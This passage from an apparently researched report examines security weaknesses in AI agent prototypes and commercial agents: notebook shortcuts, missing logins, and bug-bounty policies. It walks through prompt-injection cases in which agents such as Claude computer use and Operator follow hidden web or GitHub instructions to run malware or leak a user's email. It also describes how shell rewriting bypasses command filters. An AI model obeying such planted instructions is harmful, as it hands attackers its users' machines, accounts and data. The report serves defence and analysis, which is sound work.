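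They did recommend access restrictions to deal with undeclared consumers, which are other systems that use a model's output without its owner's knowledge and may break whenever the model changes. The purpose was to keep the system maintainable, but the same restrictions would also keep out some attackers. The paper's point that researchers and engineers often treat configuration as an afterthought, although every line is a chance to make a mistake, also applies to security. In Ray, one such line opened the dashboard to every network the machine was on.

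Sculley and colleagues blamed some of this debt on keeping researchers and engineers apart and suggested putting them on the same teams, but a company that downloads a stranger's prototype can't do this with the researchers who wrote it.

### Studies of debt in language-model and agent projects

Researchers often measure technical debt by searching for comments in which developers admit to it, such as "TODO: fix this properly". *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software* (Selvanayagam, Ghaleb and Abdellatif, 2026) used an automated detector to compare 159 language-model projects with 159 older machine-learning projects and 159 projects of other kinds.

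| | Language-model projects | Other machine learning | Other software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of comments admitting debt | 3.95% | 4.10% | 3.23% |
| Median time before removal | 553 days | 401 days | 776 days |
| Share of admissions removed | 49.1% | 53.9% | 55.8% |
| Share removed, counting only the first in each file | 4.2% | 2.8% | 4.2% |

The last row is the most relevant to prototypes. Developers removed about half of all admitted debt but hardly ever the first piece in a file. This suggests that early shortcuts tend to stay, and leaving out a login is usually an early shortcut.

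The other rows are less reliable. Selvanayagam and colleagues checked 377 of the detector's finds in language-model projects by hand, and 44% were false alarms. If that rate held for all the finds in those projects, their true share would be about 2.2%, and the error is much larger than the differences between the columns. The paper's median of 1,144 days before the first admission in a language-model file is also doubtful, because the projects dated from after November 2022 and data collection ended less than 1,144 days later, in early November 2025.

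An earlier survey, *PromptDebt* (Aljohani and Do, 2025), found a lower rate. In code that used services such as OpenAI's or frameworks such as LangChain, 6,042 of 340,840 comments (1.77%) were admissions of technical debt. Of the 998 that Aljohani and Do classified by hand, about 18% concerned language models specifically, mostly prompts, model settings and frameworks, with a few about cost and training.

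Neither study had a category for security. Selvanayagam and colleagues' scheme would probably count a comment like "TODO: add authentication" as a missing feature, so the totals may include some security debt that can't be separated out. They would also miss cases where a developer never thought about authentication and so left no comment about it.

Work on agents is at an earlier stage. Shany, Sridhar and Vaidhyanathan (2026) stated in *Watts and Debts of Agentic Frameworks* that no study had yet examined self-admitted debt in agent systems. Their study plan, published before they had results, covers five frameworks, including AutoGen, LangGraph and Google's Agent Development Kit, but compares debt with electricity use, not security. They excluded AutoGPT, another agent project, because it has to run isolated in Docker, which interfered with their measurements.

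Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues (2026), in *From AI Technical Debt to Agentic Technical Debt*, took 31 known kinds of AI debt and worked out what each might become in an agent, such as corrupted memory or one agent's error spreading to others. They point out that every outside tool gives attackers another possible way in. Their list is useful for knowing what to look for, but it doesn't show how often these problems occur. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) measured the size and commit history of MCP servers and found many active projects and a long tail of outdated ones. Its warning that the outdated servers may contain unpatched flaws is plausible, but age and size are only indirect evidence.

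The largest relevant count that includes security covers code written by AI assistants, which many people now use to build prototypes. For *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) ran code checkers on public projects before and after each of 302,579 AI-written changes. The changes introduced 484,366 problems. Most were untidy code, but 22,687 (4.7%) were security issues, about 1.5 times as many as the changes fixed. In one Microsoft data tool, GitHub Copilot added an endpoint that put a user-supplied table name straight into a database query, and the maintainer did not rewrite the code for several weeks.

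Liu and colleagues found that 22.7% of the problems they could track were still in the latest version of the code. Most of these tracked problems were untidy code, so security problems may last longer or shorter. A manual check suggests that about one in seven reported problems was a false alarm. The study had no comparison group of human programmers, so it can't show whether AI assistants leave more security debt than people do.

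### Why a notebook invites shortcuts

Many experiments with models start in a notebook, a document that mixes text, short blocks of code called cells, and the results of running them. Jupyter is the most widely used notebook software. The author can run any cell at any time, change it and run it again, while a program called the kernel keeps every value in memory. This works well for trying things out, but the code on the page may no longer match the values in memory.

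Suppose an analyst writes a notebook in which an agent reads suppliers' invoices and prepares payments. Three of its cells look like this, with the numbers showing the order in which she last ran them:

```
In [7]:  draft_only = True
In [3]:  draft_only = False    # tested one payment to myself
In [8]:  run_agent(invoices, draft_only)
```

She ran the second cell early on as a test, then ran the first to switch payments off again, so `draft_only` is true when she starts the agent and it makes no payments. If someone else runs the same cells from top to bottom, `draft_only` ends up false and the agent pays the invoices. If she had deleted the first cell after running it, the notebook would still have worked safely until she restarted the kernel.

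Pimentel, Murta and colleagues (2019), in *A Large-scale Study about Quality and Reproducibility of Jupyter Notebooks*, tested how often notebooks still work. They collected about 1.4 million notebooks from GitHub and, after removing duplicates, had 863,878 Python notebooks with a clear record of the order in which the cells had run. They reran the cells in that order, with a limit of five minutes per notebook. Only 24.11% of these notebooks finished without an error, and 4.03% gave the same results as before, or about one in six of those that finished.

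According to *Understanding experiments and research practices for reproducibility*, the most common errors included missing packages, missing files and names that the code never defined. In a follow-up study described in *Similarity-Based Assessment of Computational Reproducibility in Jupyter Notebooks* (2025), Pimentel and colleagues raised the share of notebooks with matching results from 4.90% to 15.04% by trying different cell orders.

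These figures do not measure security. A notebook can fail harmlessly because a data file is missing, or give identical results every time and still contain the password to a customer database. The figures are indirectly relevant to security because a team that can't tell what a notebook will do when it runs again can't tell whether a protection will still be on.

The notebook format discourages other precautions too. Pimentel and colleagues note that a notebook's code is hard to test separately or load into another program, so people who want to reuse it will often copy it. About 31% of the notebooks they analysed had no explanatory text, so anyone who takes over such a notebook has to guess what its author assumed. *A Study of Scientific Computational Notebook Quality* (2026) found that 29% of scientific notebooks had none.

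### Keys in cells and packages without versions

The quickest way to connect a notebook to a paid model or a database is to paste the access key into a cell. A notebook also saves its output, so if someone prints the key to check it, the key can stay in the file even after they delete it from the code.

Programmers make this mistake in every kind of file. GitGuardian, a company that searches code for secrets, found 23.8 million passwords, keys and similar items in public GitHub commits from 2024, according to *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026). About 4.6% of the public repositories it scanned contained at least one. The paper also cites academic research showing that many leaked secrets still worked long after they became public. None of these figures is specific to notebooks.

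*On Code Reuse from StackOverflow* (2023) ran a security scanner on notebook code connected with answers on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Of 7,039 warnings, almost three quarters were of low severity and only 66 were of high severity, and the study concluded that harmful copying was not a severe problem. Common warnings included possible passwords in the code, the pickle format and a module that starts other programs. A low rating for these is fair when an analyst works alone, but it would be too low for an agent that lets a model decide which program to start.

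Notebooks also don't record which versions of packages they need. Authors can list the versions in a separate file, a practice called pinning. Without it, a new installation may fetch a version the author never tested. Pinning makes results easier to reproduce, but it also preserves any flaw in the pinned version. In the software behind language models, *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (2025) found that among packages with known flaws, 87.5% of all versions were affected, so an old version of one of these packages, chosen for convenience, is likely to be flawed.

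Authors who ask an AI model for version numbers may do no better. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) found that models often chose versions with serious known flaws. In 81.8% of model-flaw pairs, the flaw was public before the model's training data ended. The models seem to repeat old versions because they appear so often in text on the web. A list of pinned versions therefore needs someone to keep it up to date, and prototypes tend to have no one doing that.

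### How Jupyter got its login

Jupyter combines notebook files with a server that runs their cells and shows the results in a browser. *Exploring the Jupyter Ecosystem* (2025) reported no security issues in notebook documents but found many in the servers and deployment tools around them. In one case, a malicious notebook could attack the browser session of anyone who opened it. The study attributes the problem to Jupyter being designed for one person on one computer but now facing the usual attacks on websites. In some of the code changes studied, developers deliberately loosened security controls because certificates and similar settings were too much trouble for people who wanted notebooks to work immediately.

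Anyone who can reach a Jupyter server that requires no login can do whatever its owner can, such as copying keys out of notebooks, reading files or starting programs. Project Jupyter's *Security release* (December 2016) announced versions 4.3.0 and 4.3.1 with "important security fixes". From 4.3.0, the server generated a token at startup and required it by default, though users could set a password instead.

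The developers made the change easy to accept. According to Project Jupyter's *Jupyter notebook changelog*, the server normally opens the user's browser and passes the token along, so most people never have to type it. Someone who opens a different browser can get a link containing the token with one command. Some users still objected. In *How Do You Disable Authentication* (2016), a mailing-list discussion from the same month, one developer named the setting that turns the token off but advised against using it, and another stressed that the developers had added the login for security.

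Since then, servers without a login have usually lacked one because someone turned the login off or was running an old version. It is hard to tell how many break-ins the new default prevented, because attacks that fail at the login page are rarely reported.

Restricting access to localhost was not enough to protect Jupyter either. According to Project Jupyter's *Changelog*, version 5.6.0 added a check against DNS rebinding. The check was apparently off by default at first because it caused problems on Macs. A web page could later use the same technique to reach a copy of Ray running on a developer's own machine.

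Jupyter and Ray are both designed to run whatever code their users send, but Jupyter had a default login almost nine years before Ray had even an optional one. Anyscale argued that this design made a login irrelevant, whereas Project Jupyter's *Security in the Jupyter Server* says it is important to restrict access to the server because that access "means access to running arbitrary code". Jupyter had the easier task, since it had to pass a token to one browser rather than to every machine in a cluster. But its experience shows that a tool for experiments can require a login without becoming awkward to use.

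### An invoice notebook becomes a nightly service

Suppose the analyst's manager likes the invoice agent and wants it to run every night. A colleague sets this up in an afternoon, and each step breaks an assumption that held when the analyst ran the agent at her desk.

1. He exports the notebook as a script. The notebook assumed that its author would choose the order of the cells. The script runs them from top to bottom, so `draft_only` ends up false and the agent can make payments.
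2. He saves the script in the company's shared code repository. The analyst had pasted in her own key to the payment system, on the assumption that nobody else would open the file. Now every employee with access to the repository can copy a key that has all her permissions.
3. He installs the packages on a server. The notebook assumed the versions on her laptop but didn't list them, so the server gets the newest ones. If one of them changes how the agent asks for approval, nobody has tested the result.
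4. He connects the agent to the mailbox where invoices arrive. She had tested it on thirty old invoices that she picked herself. Anyone can write to the mailbox, so an attacker can send an invoice with hidden text telling the agent that a supplier has changed banks.
5. He schedules the script for two in the morning. She had watched every run and could have stopped it when an unfamiliar account number appeared. At night nobody is watching.
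6. He makes the script print its settings whenever something fails, and passes the error message back to the agent so that it can try again. In the notebook, printed text went only to her screen. Now the key is among the text that the model reads, and a malicious invoice could ask for it.
7. He leaves a Jupyter server running on the machine so that he can make repairs from home, opens it to the internet and turns off the token because the login page annoys him. Jupyter's original design assumed one user at one computer. Anyone who finds the address can now run code next to the payment key.

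The sixth step is easy to overlook. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) describes how this happens in agent skills, where a program prints a credential and the output goes into the model's context. It notes that existing tools for finding secrets don't cover this because they look for keys written in code.

Some of the repairs take little work. If the colleague had run the whole notebook from the top with a test account, he would have seen the unwanted payments before they involved real money. He could also have moved the key from the script to a secret store, a service that gives keys only to approved programs. Attackers target these stores too. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* recounts that in June 2024 Hugging Face disclosed unauthorised access to the secrets of applications on its Spaces hosting service and advised affected users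 to replace their keys.

The best single fix would be to give the service its own account, which can prepare payments but not send them, and to have the analyst approve each morning's batch. The agent might still accept a false invoice, and someone might still steal the key, but neither would be enough to move money. This protection depends on the analyst checking the account numbers, which will get harder to keep doing once the agent has been right for several months.

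## Are agents built by commercial teams any safer?

The invoice agent became dangerous because someone turned a notebook into a service in an afternoon. A company that sells agents can take longer, and it usually has coding standards and security reviews. If the agents in the earlier cases had flaws because they began as prototypes, agents that commercial teams build for sale should have fewer flaws.

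### IBM's tests of two commercial agents

In 2025, Eykholt and colleagues at IBM Research ran penetration tests (authorised attacks) on two proprietary agent products. Both had gone through stricter development and review than open-source projects usually do.

The first product was an assistant that helped developers fix bugs on GitHub. When the owner of a code repository tagged a bug report, the assistant copied the repository, looked for the cause and suggested a fix. The testers found that a stranger who could only file bug reports could run any command on the servers that hosted the assistant.

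The development team had tried to prevent this by limiting the assistant to a short list of shell commands. They based the list on the commands it had often used in benchmark tests and left out those they considered dangerous. But two of the listed commands had little-known features that start other programs. An attacker could put instructions to use those features in a bug report and hide the text with GitHub's formatting, so that the owner saw an ordinary report while the assistant read everything.

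The container around the assistant gave little protection. The testers connected from inside it to their own server and reached stored copies of other repositories that used the assistant. The company's monitoring raised no alarm because the commands came from a trusted internal service.

When the testers asked about precautions, the team replied that users who tagged a report were "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". The team had also trusted the cloud servers because they had hosted ordinary applications safely.

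The second product was the agent-building playground whose developers left safeguards to its users. When the testers asked its model for code that would give them remote control of the server, the model's output included a warning that the code might be unsafe, but the model ran it anyway. A debugging screen also let users run their own code without involving the model. Files stayed on the server between sessions, so one user might have been able to read another's files.

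Two products are too few to show how common such flaws are. Both were also partly experimental in origin, since one had grown out of a chat playground and the other used a command list drawn from benchmarks. The tests are good evidence that a formal review can miss a prototype's assumptions, but weaker evidence about commercial agents designed with hostile users in mind from the start.

Eykholt and colleagues also wanted to know whether agent security had improved by 2026. They examined OpenClaw's code from February of that year, because commercial agents often borrow from projects like it. OpenClaw had added several layers of protection, but its permission rules were so complicated that owners could misconfigure them. An attacker who hijacked its main session, which wasn't in a sandbox by default, could also have changed OpenClaw's own code. The researchers didn't retest the two commercial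 products, so their findings don't show whether those products became safer.

### Research previews

AI labs also sell agents that they describe as unfinished. In a "research preview", paying customers get a working agent with warnings about its risks, and the lab learns from how they use it. Unlike researchers who release a free prototype, the lab can limit who gets access. Anthropic has released several agents as research previews or betas.

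| Product | First release | General release |
|---|---|---|
| Computer use | October 2024, as a beta | 20 August 2026 |
| Claude for Chrome | August 2025, as a research preview | 26 August 2026 |
| Cowork | January 2026, as a research preview | 9 April 2026 |

Computer use lets Claude operate a desktop by looking at screenshots and controlling the mouse and keyboard. Anthropic gave developers a demonstration that ran in a Docker container. Willison, who tried it on launch day, noted that the documentation and the demonstration's instructions both had a large red "Caution" box.

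That month, the security researcher Johann Rehberger made a web page that could take over the demonstration, as he describes in Embrace The Red's *ZombAIs*. Claude downloaded his program from the page, searched for the file, made it executable and ran it. The program then connected to Rehberger's server and let him send it commands. In the standard set-up, an attacker would have controlled only the container, which is serious only if the user has put something valuable in it. Rehberger later used exactly the same text to hijack an open-source agent, according to Embrace The Red's *ZombAI Exploit with OpenHands*, so the weakness was not limited to Anthropic's code.

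Computer use is no longer in beta on Anthropic's own platform, but its documentation, *Computer use tool*, still warns that Claude will sometimes follow commands in web pages or images even when they conflict with the user's instructions. Anthropic now scans screenshots for such commands by default. It still advises developers to use an isolated machine, restrict which websites Claude can visit, and keep sensitive data such as login details away from Claude.

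That advice is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's *Build production agents with computer use*, which announced the general release. Its example is an agent that files claims through an insurer's website, a task that can hardly avoid logins and sensitive data. It also says that customers can now use the tool with health data covered by US privacy law.

### Claude for Chrome and a leftover onboarding feature

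Claude for Chrome, later renamed Claude in Chrome, is a browser extension that reads pages, clicks and types using the accounts the user has already signed in to. In *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, Anthropic invited 1,000 subscribers to test it, asked for people without sensitive set-ups, and advised them not to use it on financial, legal or medical sites. The extension asked for confirmation before high-risk actions such as purchases, and Anthropic blocked it from some kinds of site. Anthropic reported that even with the new safeguards, malicious instructions worked in 11.2% of its own tests.

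Anthropic then opened a beta to all subscribers on its Max plan in November 2025. Its *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* (2025) record that the beta was extended to every paid plan on 18 December.

Eight days later, the security company Koi reported that any website could send the extension instructions as if they came from the user. A feature that showed new users how the extension worked accepted prompts from any address ending in `.claude.ai`. An outside supplier used one of those addresses for CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots, and an old version of its software there had a flaw. An attacker's page could load that version invisibly and use it to send Claude a prompt.

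Anthropic fixed the extension in 20 days by making it accept messages only from claude.ai itself. It later reopened the report to get the supplier to fix the CAPTCHA too, and that second fix protected people with older versions of the extension. Users of the reference Postgres server never got that kind of follow-up.

Anthropic handled a later problem less well. In April 2026, the security company LayerX found that other browser extensions could send commands to Claude, and Anthropic responded by limiting outside requests to nine fixed tasks. Three of the tasks read the user's Gmail, calendar or latest Google document. The Hacker News (2026) reported in July that another extension able to run scripts on claude.ai could still start them by imitating a click on the onboarding button. Browsers record whether a click came from a person, but Anthropic's code didn't check this.

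By default, the user still had to approve the task, but it ran silently if the user had chosen "Act without asking". Manifold Security, which reported the flaw on 21 May, said one line of code would fix it. Anthropic closed the report because it was already tracking the underlying problem, but the faulty code was unchanged eight releases later.

According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, Claude no longer needs approval for every action, because an automated classifier checks whether each action matches the user's request. The announcement doesn't mention the forged click. If that flaw remained, the classifier might miss it, because a forged click produces what looks like a request from the user.

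### Cowork and OpenAI's Operator

Cowork, which reads, edits and creates files on the user's computer, had a much shorter preview. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic launches Claude Cowork, a file-managing AI agent*, reports that only subscribers paying $100 or $200 a month could use it at first. Three months later, Anthropic dropped the preview label and offered Cowork on all paid plans, according to Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Opens Claude Cowork to All Paid Plans on macOS, Windows*.

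In August, Anthropic also put Cowork in the Chrome extension's side panel. Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork* says that Cowork asks before taking certain costly or irreversible actions, and that the extension is off by default for large organisations on the Enterprise plan. It also says that the safeguards "cannot eliminate" the risk of prompt injection, so the end of a research preview doesn't mean that the lab considers the problem solved.

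OpenAI had similar trouble with Operator, a browsing agent it released as a research preview in January 2025. Ethiack's *Agentic Problems and the Rise of Zombie AIs* describes how Rehberger posted instructions in a GitHub issue that sent Operator to the user's profile on Hacker News. Operator copied the user's private email address from there and pasted it into a page that collected it for the attacker. OpenAI fixed the weakness within weeks but didn't make clear how.

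### What Anthropic's test results measure

Anthropic has published more figures on prompt injection than most developers have. The figures show progress, but they also show how much a result depends on which attacks the test includes.

| Published | Model and attacks | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Preview version, 123 test cases | 23.6% | 11.2% |
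| November 2025 | Opus 4.5, automated attacker | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| August 2026 | Opus 4.5 with safeguards from November 2025, stronger attacks | 17.6% | 16.7% |
| August 2026 | Opus 5 with current safeguards, stronger attacks | 3.8% | 0% |

In the two middle rows, the November safeguards seemed to stop most attacks on Opus 4.5 but made almost no difference against attacks that professional testers wrote later. The two tests used different model settings and grading methods, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but different grading is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

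The 0% for Opus 5 likewise comes from testing against the attacks Anthropic had in August. Another recent model, Fable 5, still failed 0.3% of the time. Anthropic warned when it published the 1.4% figure that a 1% attack success rate was a "meaningful risk" and that no browser agent was immune. An attacker who can reach thousands of users with the same instructions needs only a few attempts to succeed.

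### Why command filters fail

Many coding agents compare each shell command with a list of forbidden patterns before running it. *GuardFall*, Adversa AI's June 2026 survey of eleven popular open-source agents, found the same weakness that undermined OpenClaw's command approval. The shell rewrites a command's text before executing it, so the command that runs may differ from the one the filter checked. In the harmless command `echo $HOME`, for instance, the shell replaces `$HOME` with the path of the user's home folder after the filter has checked the command.

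An attacker can write a forbidden command so that it becomes recognisable only after this rewriting. Adding patterns doesn't solve the problem, because one command can be written in many ways. Ordinary utilities can also delete or overwrite files when given certain options. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes a larger test of 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from GitHub. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were fragile, depending on the type of bypass.

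SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026) overstates the finding when it reports that attackers could get around the command filters in ten of the tools. Five of those ten relied on something other than a filter.

| Main protection | Agents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Filter that reads the raw text | 3 | Nearly all the bypasses worked |
| Filter that first splits the command into words | 2 | Some bypasses worked |
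| User's approval, with no filter | 3 | No protection once the user turns on automatic approval |
| Container | 2 | Protected the computer until the user turned the container off |
| Continue's filter | 1 | No bypass ran without permission in the default mode |

Adversa AI also attacked the agents while a model was running them. These attacks worked only if the model accepted disguised instructions and the user had turned on automatic approval or turned off the container. Both settings are common when an agent runs unattended.

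Continue, the resistant tool, splits a command as the shell would and examines any commands nested inside before judging it. It asks the user if the command's meaning depends on a value that the shell will fill in later, or if the command passes text to another program that could execute it. It refuses a short list of destructive commands even if the user's settings allow them.

The drawback of this caution is that many harmless commands also trigger a question. Continue's command-line version has an automatic mode that skips the questions, and in that mode 18 of 24 test commands ran or would have run. The other six were on the list of commands it always refuses.

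The survey doesn't show a consistent difference in safety between research and commercial agents. SWE-agent, which began as a university research project, ran its commands in a disposable container by default. Goose came from the payments company Block and relied on a filter that missed 22 of 23 test cases. One possible reason is that researchers who run benchmarks need a clean environment for each task, so containers were useful to them even apart from security.

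### Flaws that a repair can remove

A missing login and a successful prompt injection can both let a stranger control an agent, but developers can completely remove only the first. Once a server requires a valid password, it locks out everyone without one, and developers can test that it does. Koi's attack also stopped working when Anthropic corrected the extension's address check. Developers can make prompt injection less likely to succeed, but the model still has to read text from strangers and decide what to do with it.

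Finished commercial agents have had many fixable flaws. Rashidi describes two in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. One let a malicious project run code before the user agreed to trust it, and the other let a project steal access keys before then. Anthropic fixed both. At the Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin in 2026, contestants demonstrated vulnerabilities in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the code editor Cursor. The rules excluded attacks that only changed a model's output or needed an unsafe mode, so contestants had to break a security boundary during normal use.

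Commercial agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes an attack on the command-line versions of Claude Code and Codex that let the attacker run code without authorisation. The user only had to ask the agent to check an outside library for security problems, a task that AI companies advertise.

Some attacks combine the two kinds of weakness. In IBM's test of the GitHub assistant, ordinary engineering could have removed the hidden text, blocked the dangerous commands and isolated the container. But the assistant also tended to treat a bug report as correct even when the report contradicted the code. A stranger could therefore report an invented error and get the assistant to suggest a harmful repair, even in a perfect sandbox. The developers would still need someone to review the repair carefully.

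Isolation also offers less protection with a browser agent than with a research demonstration in an empty container, because it doesn't protect the email and other accounts that the owner wants the agent to use. The same is true of running OpenClaw on a separate Mac Mini.

### The missing comparison

These cases show that commercial agents can have the same kinds of flaws as neglected research prototypes. No study appears to have compared matched prototypes and products, so it is unclear whether commercial agents have fewer flaws on average.

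Counts of known vulnerabilities can't show whether commercial agents are safer, because some agents get more scrutiny than others. Anyone can inspect open-source code, but outsiders usually have to study a commercial service without seeing its code. Popular products attract more researchers, and their makers may pay for vulnerability reports. Adversa AI tested no closed-source agents, and IBM's testers worked faster because they had access to the GitHub assistant's code.

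Nguyen and Husain (2025), in *Penetration Testing of Agentic AI*, show how a more controlled comparison could be done. They built the same imaginary university information system in two open-source frameworks, AutoGen and CrewAI, with the same tools and data, and tried 13 attacks on each version with each of five models. The AutoGen version refused 52.3% of the attacks and the CrewAI version 30.8%, so the framework can matter even when the model is the same. But each framework had only 65 trials, the models are now old, and neither framework represents a finished commercial product. Refusal rates are also of little use for detecting missing logins or faulty address checks.

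A better study would test one agent before and after a commercial team prepared it for release, using the same model and the same amount of testing. A lab that ends a research preview may still have both versions. Anthropic's comparison of its 2025 and 2026 safeguards comes close for prompt injection, but the model changed along with the safeguards, and the comparison didn't cover ordinary software flaws such as the forged click.

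## What labs can do when they release a prototype

Nobody appears to have measured how much safer a prototype becomes when a commercial team prepares it for sale. But the earlier cases show which omissions hurt users, and the lab releasing the code could correct many of them itself. Its six main options are a warning label, safe defaults, a security review, a policy on vulnerability reports, a procedure for retiring code, and a transfer to people with paid time to maintain it. These range from a label that takes a few minutes to write to a transfer that can cost several salaries.

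### Warning labels

Google's *Releasing and Publicizing* requires employees to add the sentence "This is not an officially supported Google product" to every open-source project that isn't an official product. Google explains that these projects may have fewer staff and limited updates. Readers can't tell from the label whether the code is safe to run.

OpenAI was more explicit about Swarm, an experimental library for coordinating several agents. The library's original front page, *Swarm (experimental, educational)*, said that it was not for production, had no official support, and that OpenAI would not review reported issues or proposed changes. The warning spread beyond OpenAI. The Decoder's *OpenAI introduces experimental multi-agent framework Swarm* described the library as experimental, and *Swarm-TS*, an unofficial version in the programming language TypeScript, repeated the advice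 against production use.

But people can repeat a warning without acting on it. According to the repository's record at Ecosyste.ms, three public lists of tools for production AI systems included Swarm, and two of those entries called it "educational".

A label would probably work better if it named the danger and appeared when the user was about to create it. For example, when someone changes a setting to let other computers connect, the program could warn that anyone on the network will be able to run commands, then wait for the user to confirm. LangChain's `allow_dangerous_code` option works similarly. There seems to be no study of whether such prompts change what developers do.

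The main objection to labels is that they can protect the lab's reputation without protecting users. For example, AutoJack would have worked even against a developer who had read and followed Microsoft's warning.

### Safe defaults

Safe defaults also protect people who never read the warning. The most important defaults for an agent are to listen only on localhost, require a login and run commands in a sandbox. Researchers have used web pages to reach AutoGen Studio, Ray and OpenClaw running on a user's computer, so listening only on localhost is not enough without a login.

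The evidence for safe defaults is better than for any other remedy. Jupyter has required a token since 2016, and most users never have to type it. PyTorch's safer default for loading models protects people who run unmaintained research code. Safe defaults are easier to introduce at release, before anyone depends on unsafe ones. Ray's developers have spent a year introducing a login in stages because a sudden change would have broken working clusters.

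A login for a single user may take a day to build. A sandbox takes longer, but researchers who run benchmarks often have one already, as SWE-agent's developers did.

Users may turn these protections off, as some do with Jupyter's token and the containers around coding agents, but anyone who keeps the default settings stays protected. A protection with a hidden gap, like AutoGen Studio's login, is a more serious problem because careful users rely on it. Labs should therefore test whether any address their program serves, including WebSocket addresses, can be reached without the token.

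### A review scaled to what the agent can touch

Google already has a release process in which it could ask about security. *Releasing Code* applies this process to side projects, interns' projects and the code that accompanies research papers. The initial steps take between ten minutes and an hour. However, *Preparing For Release* says that reviewers in Google's open-source office concentrate on licensing and legal issues. It asks authors to make sure that the code has no unreviewed security implications "for Google", which is different from checking whether the code endangers outsiders who install it.

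Microsoft describes automatic legal alerts, and a legal and business review for certain uses of open source. Anthropic and OpenAI do not appear to publish comparable rules for releasing code.

A lab that wants to add security questions could start with OpenSSF's *Open Source Project Security Baseline* (2026), a list of criteria from the organisation behind Scorecard. It covers areas such as access control and vulnerability management, and groups the criteria by a project's maturity. But maturity is a poor guide to how dangerous an agent is, because even a week-old agent may have access to its owner's shell and email.

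A lab can decide how much security work a prototype needs by asking what the agent reads, what it can do and whose credentials it uses. If the agent only answers questions about files its owner supplies, an hour of checks is probably enough. If it runs code or accepts connections, the lab should spend several days on the login and sandbox. If it reads strangers' text and can act through real accounts, someone outside the team should test it by attacking it before release, which may take weeks.

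AI has made it much easier to search for flaws. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities that its models had found in 680 open-source projects, after people reviewed the reports. It knew of patches for 629, or about 12%. That share may rise, since some maintainers may not have had long to respond. Still, the gap suggests that finding flaws is now easier than getting them fixed, which favours reviewing a prototype before release, while its developers are still working on the code.

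A review can also make a prototype seem safer than it is. IBM's testers found serious flaws in two commercial products that had passed stricter reviews than most open-source code gets. And reviewers who test a browsing agent learn little about how safe it will be once a user connects it to a payment system.

### Which reports the four labs accept

A lab can accept vulnerability reports on its research code without paying for them. The policies of the four labs differ on both points.

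| Lab | Reports on research or sample code | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Accepts them for research previews; the MCP reference servers it created no longer take reports | Treats previews as "non-core" for their first month |
| Google | Accepted them until October 2026, when it paused most open-source reports | None for research, experimental or archived code |
| Microsoft | Accepts them for every repository in its GitHub organisations | Usually none for AutoGen, samples or prototype components |
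| OpenAI | Covers software it distributes, without mentioning research code | Depends on the rules of its bounty programme |

Before the pause, Google paid up to $7,500 for a flaw in its most sensitive open-source products. It put projects that accompany research in a "low-priority" tier, along with samples and archived code, and paid nothing for flaws in that tier. Its rules were otherwise quite favorable to users, since Google counted bad defaults and insecure examples in documentation as vulnerabilities.

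Google suspended its open-source bug bounty on 1 October 2026 because of a surge in automated reports, most of them invalid, according to *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026). Google still accepts reports of supply-chain attacks, such as tampering with a package before users download it. Flaws in open-source projects closely linked to its AI products go to a separate programme, so the pause may have little effect on Google's agents.

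Under the security policy in AutoGen's repository, Microsoft accepts reports on any repository in its GitHub organisations. However, its *Open Source Bounty Program* pays $300 to $15,000 for flaws in named projects, which include Agent Framework but not AutoGen. On 8 June 2026, ten days before it published AutoJack, Microsoft also excluded sample code and prototype components from the bounties, and gave DevUI as an example.

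Microsoft (2025) announced a wider bounty for critical flaws in anyone's code, but only if they directly affect Microsoft's online services. A flaw like AutoJack, which lets an attacker into a developer's own computer, probably wouldn't qualify. Microsoft may still pay a standard award for a report outside the open-source programme. Even so, outsiders have the least financial reason to inspect prototypes, which the company has probably also tested least.

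For the first month after releasing a research preview, Anthropic treats security reports about it as "non-core". This is understandable while developers are still fixing obvious faults, but early users are exposed during that month too. Anthropic may pay $100 for a report that leads only to a change in its documentation. Microsoft's open-source programme normally pays nothing for such reports, although a clearer warning about a setting could prevent break-ins.

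OpenAI (2025) promises CVE entries for important, exploitable flaws in software that it distributes, but not for misconfigurations. It is unclear whether OpenAI would classify a prototype's lack of a login as a flaw or a misconfiguration. It also invites reports of flaws in "our systems" and leaves the details to its bounty rules. OpenAI's separate *Safety Bug Bounty* covers actions by its agentic products that cause plausible and material harm.

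A lab could accept vulnerability reports on everything it has published, including archived packages that people can still install, and pay only for the most important reports. It could promise to respond to every valid report with a fix, a public warning or the withdrawal of the package. When Trend Micro reported the flaw in the archived SQLite server, Anthropic replied that it was "out of scope" and took none of these steps.

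Reports of security flaws could overwhelm a small team, and ending rewards for them may not help much. OpenClaw had no budget for rewards, yet its maintainers still had to close as invalid more than half of the reports they received. Anthropic requires a working demonstration of each flaw and may close unproven reports from scanners or AI models. The same rule would suit research code, especially if the demonstration had to work on a default installation.

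### Retiring a prototype: Swarm and the Agents SDK

OpenAI released Swarm in October 2024 and replaced it with the Agents SDK in March 2025, according to *OpenAI Agents SDK vs Swarm* (Chen, 2026). Swarm had fewer than 1,000 lines of code. A developer gave each agent written instructions and a list of Python functions, and one agent could hand the conversation to a second by calling a function that returned the second agent. Swarm sent the conversation to a model, ran the functions the model called, and repeated this until the model stopped calling functions.

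Swarm was less exposed than AutoGen Studio or Ray because it had no server for strangers to connect to. The danger depended on the functions that developers supplied. Swarm ran them without asking for approval, and by default it set no limit on the number of turns. One of OpenAI's examples was a shopping agent that could refund orders. If a developer had connected such an agent to a public chat box and a real payment account, a visitor might have persuaded it to issue refunds that weren't owed.

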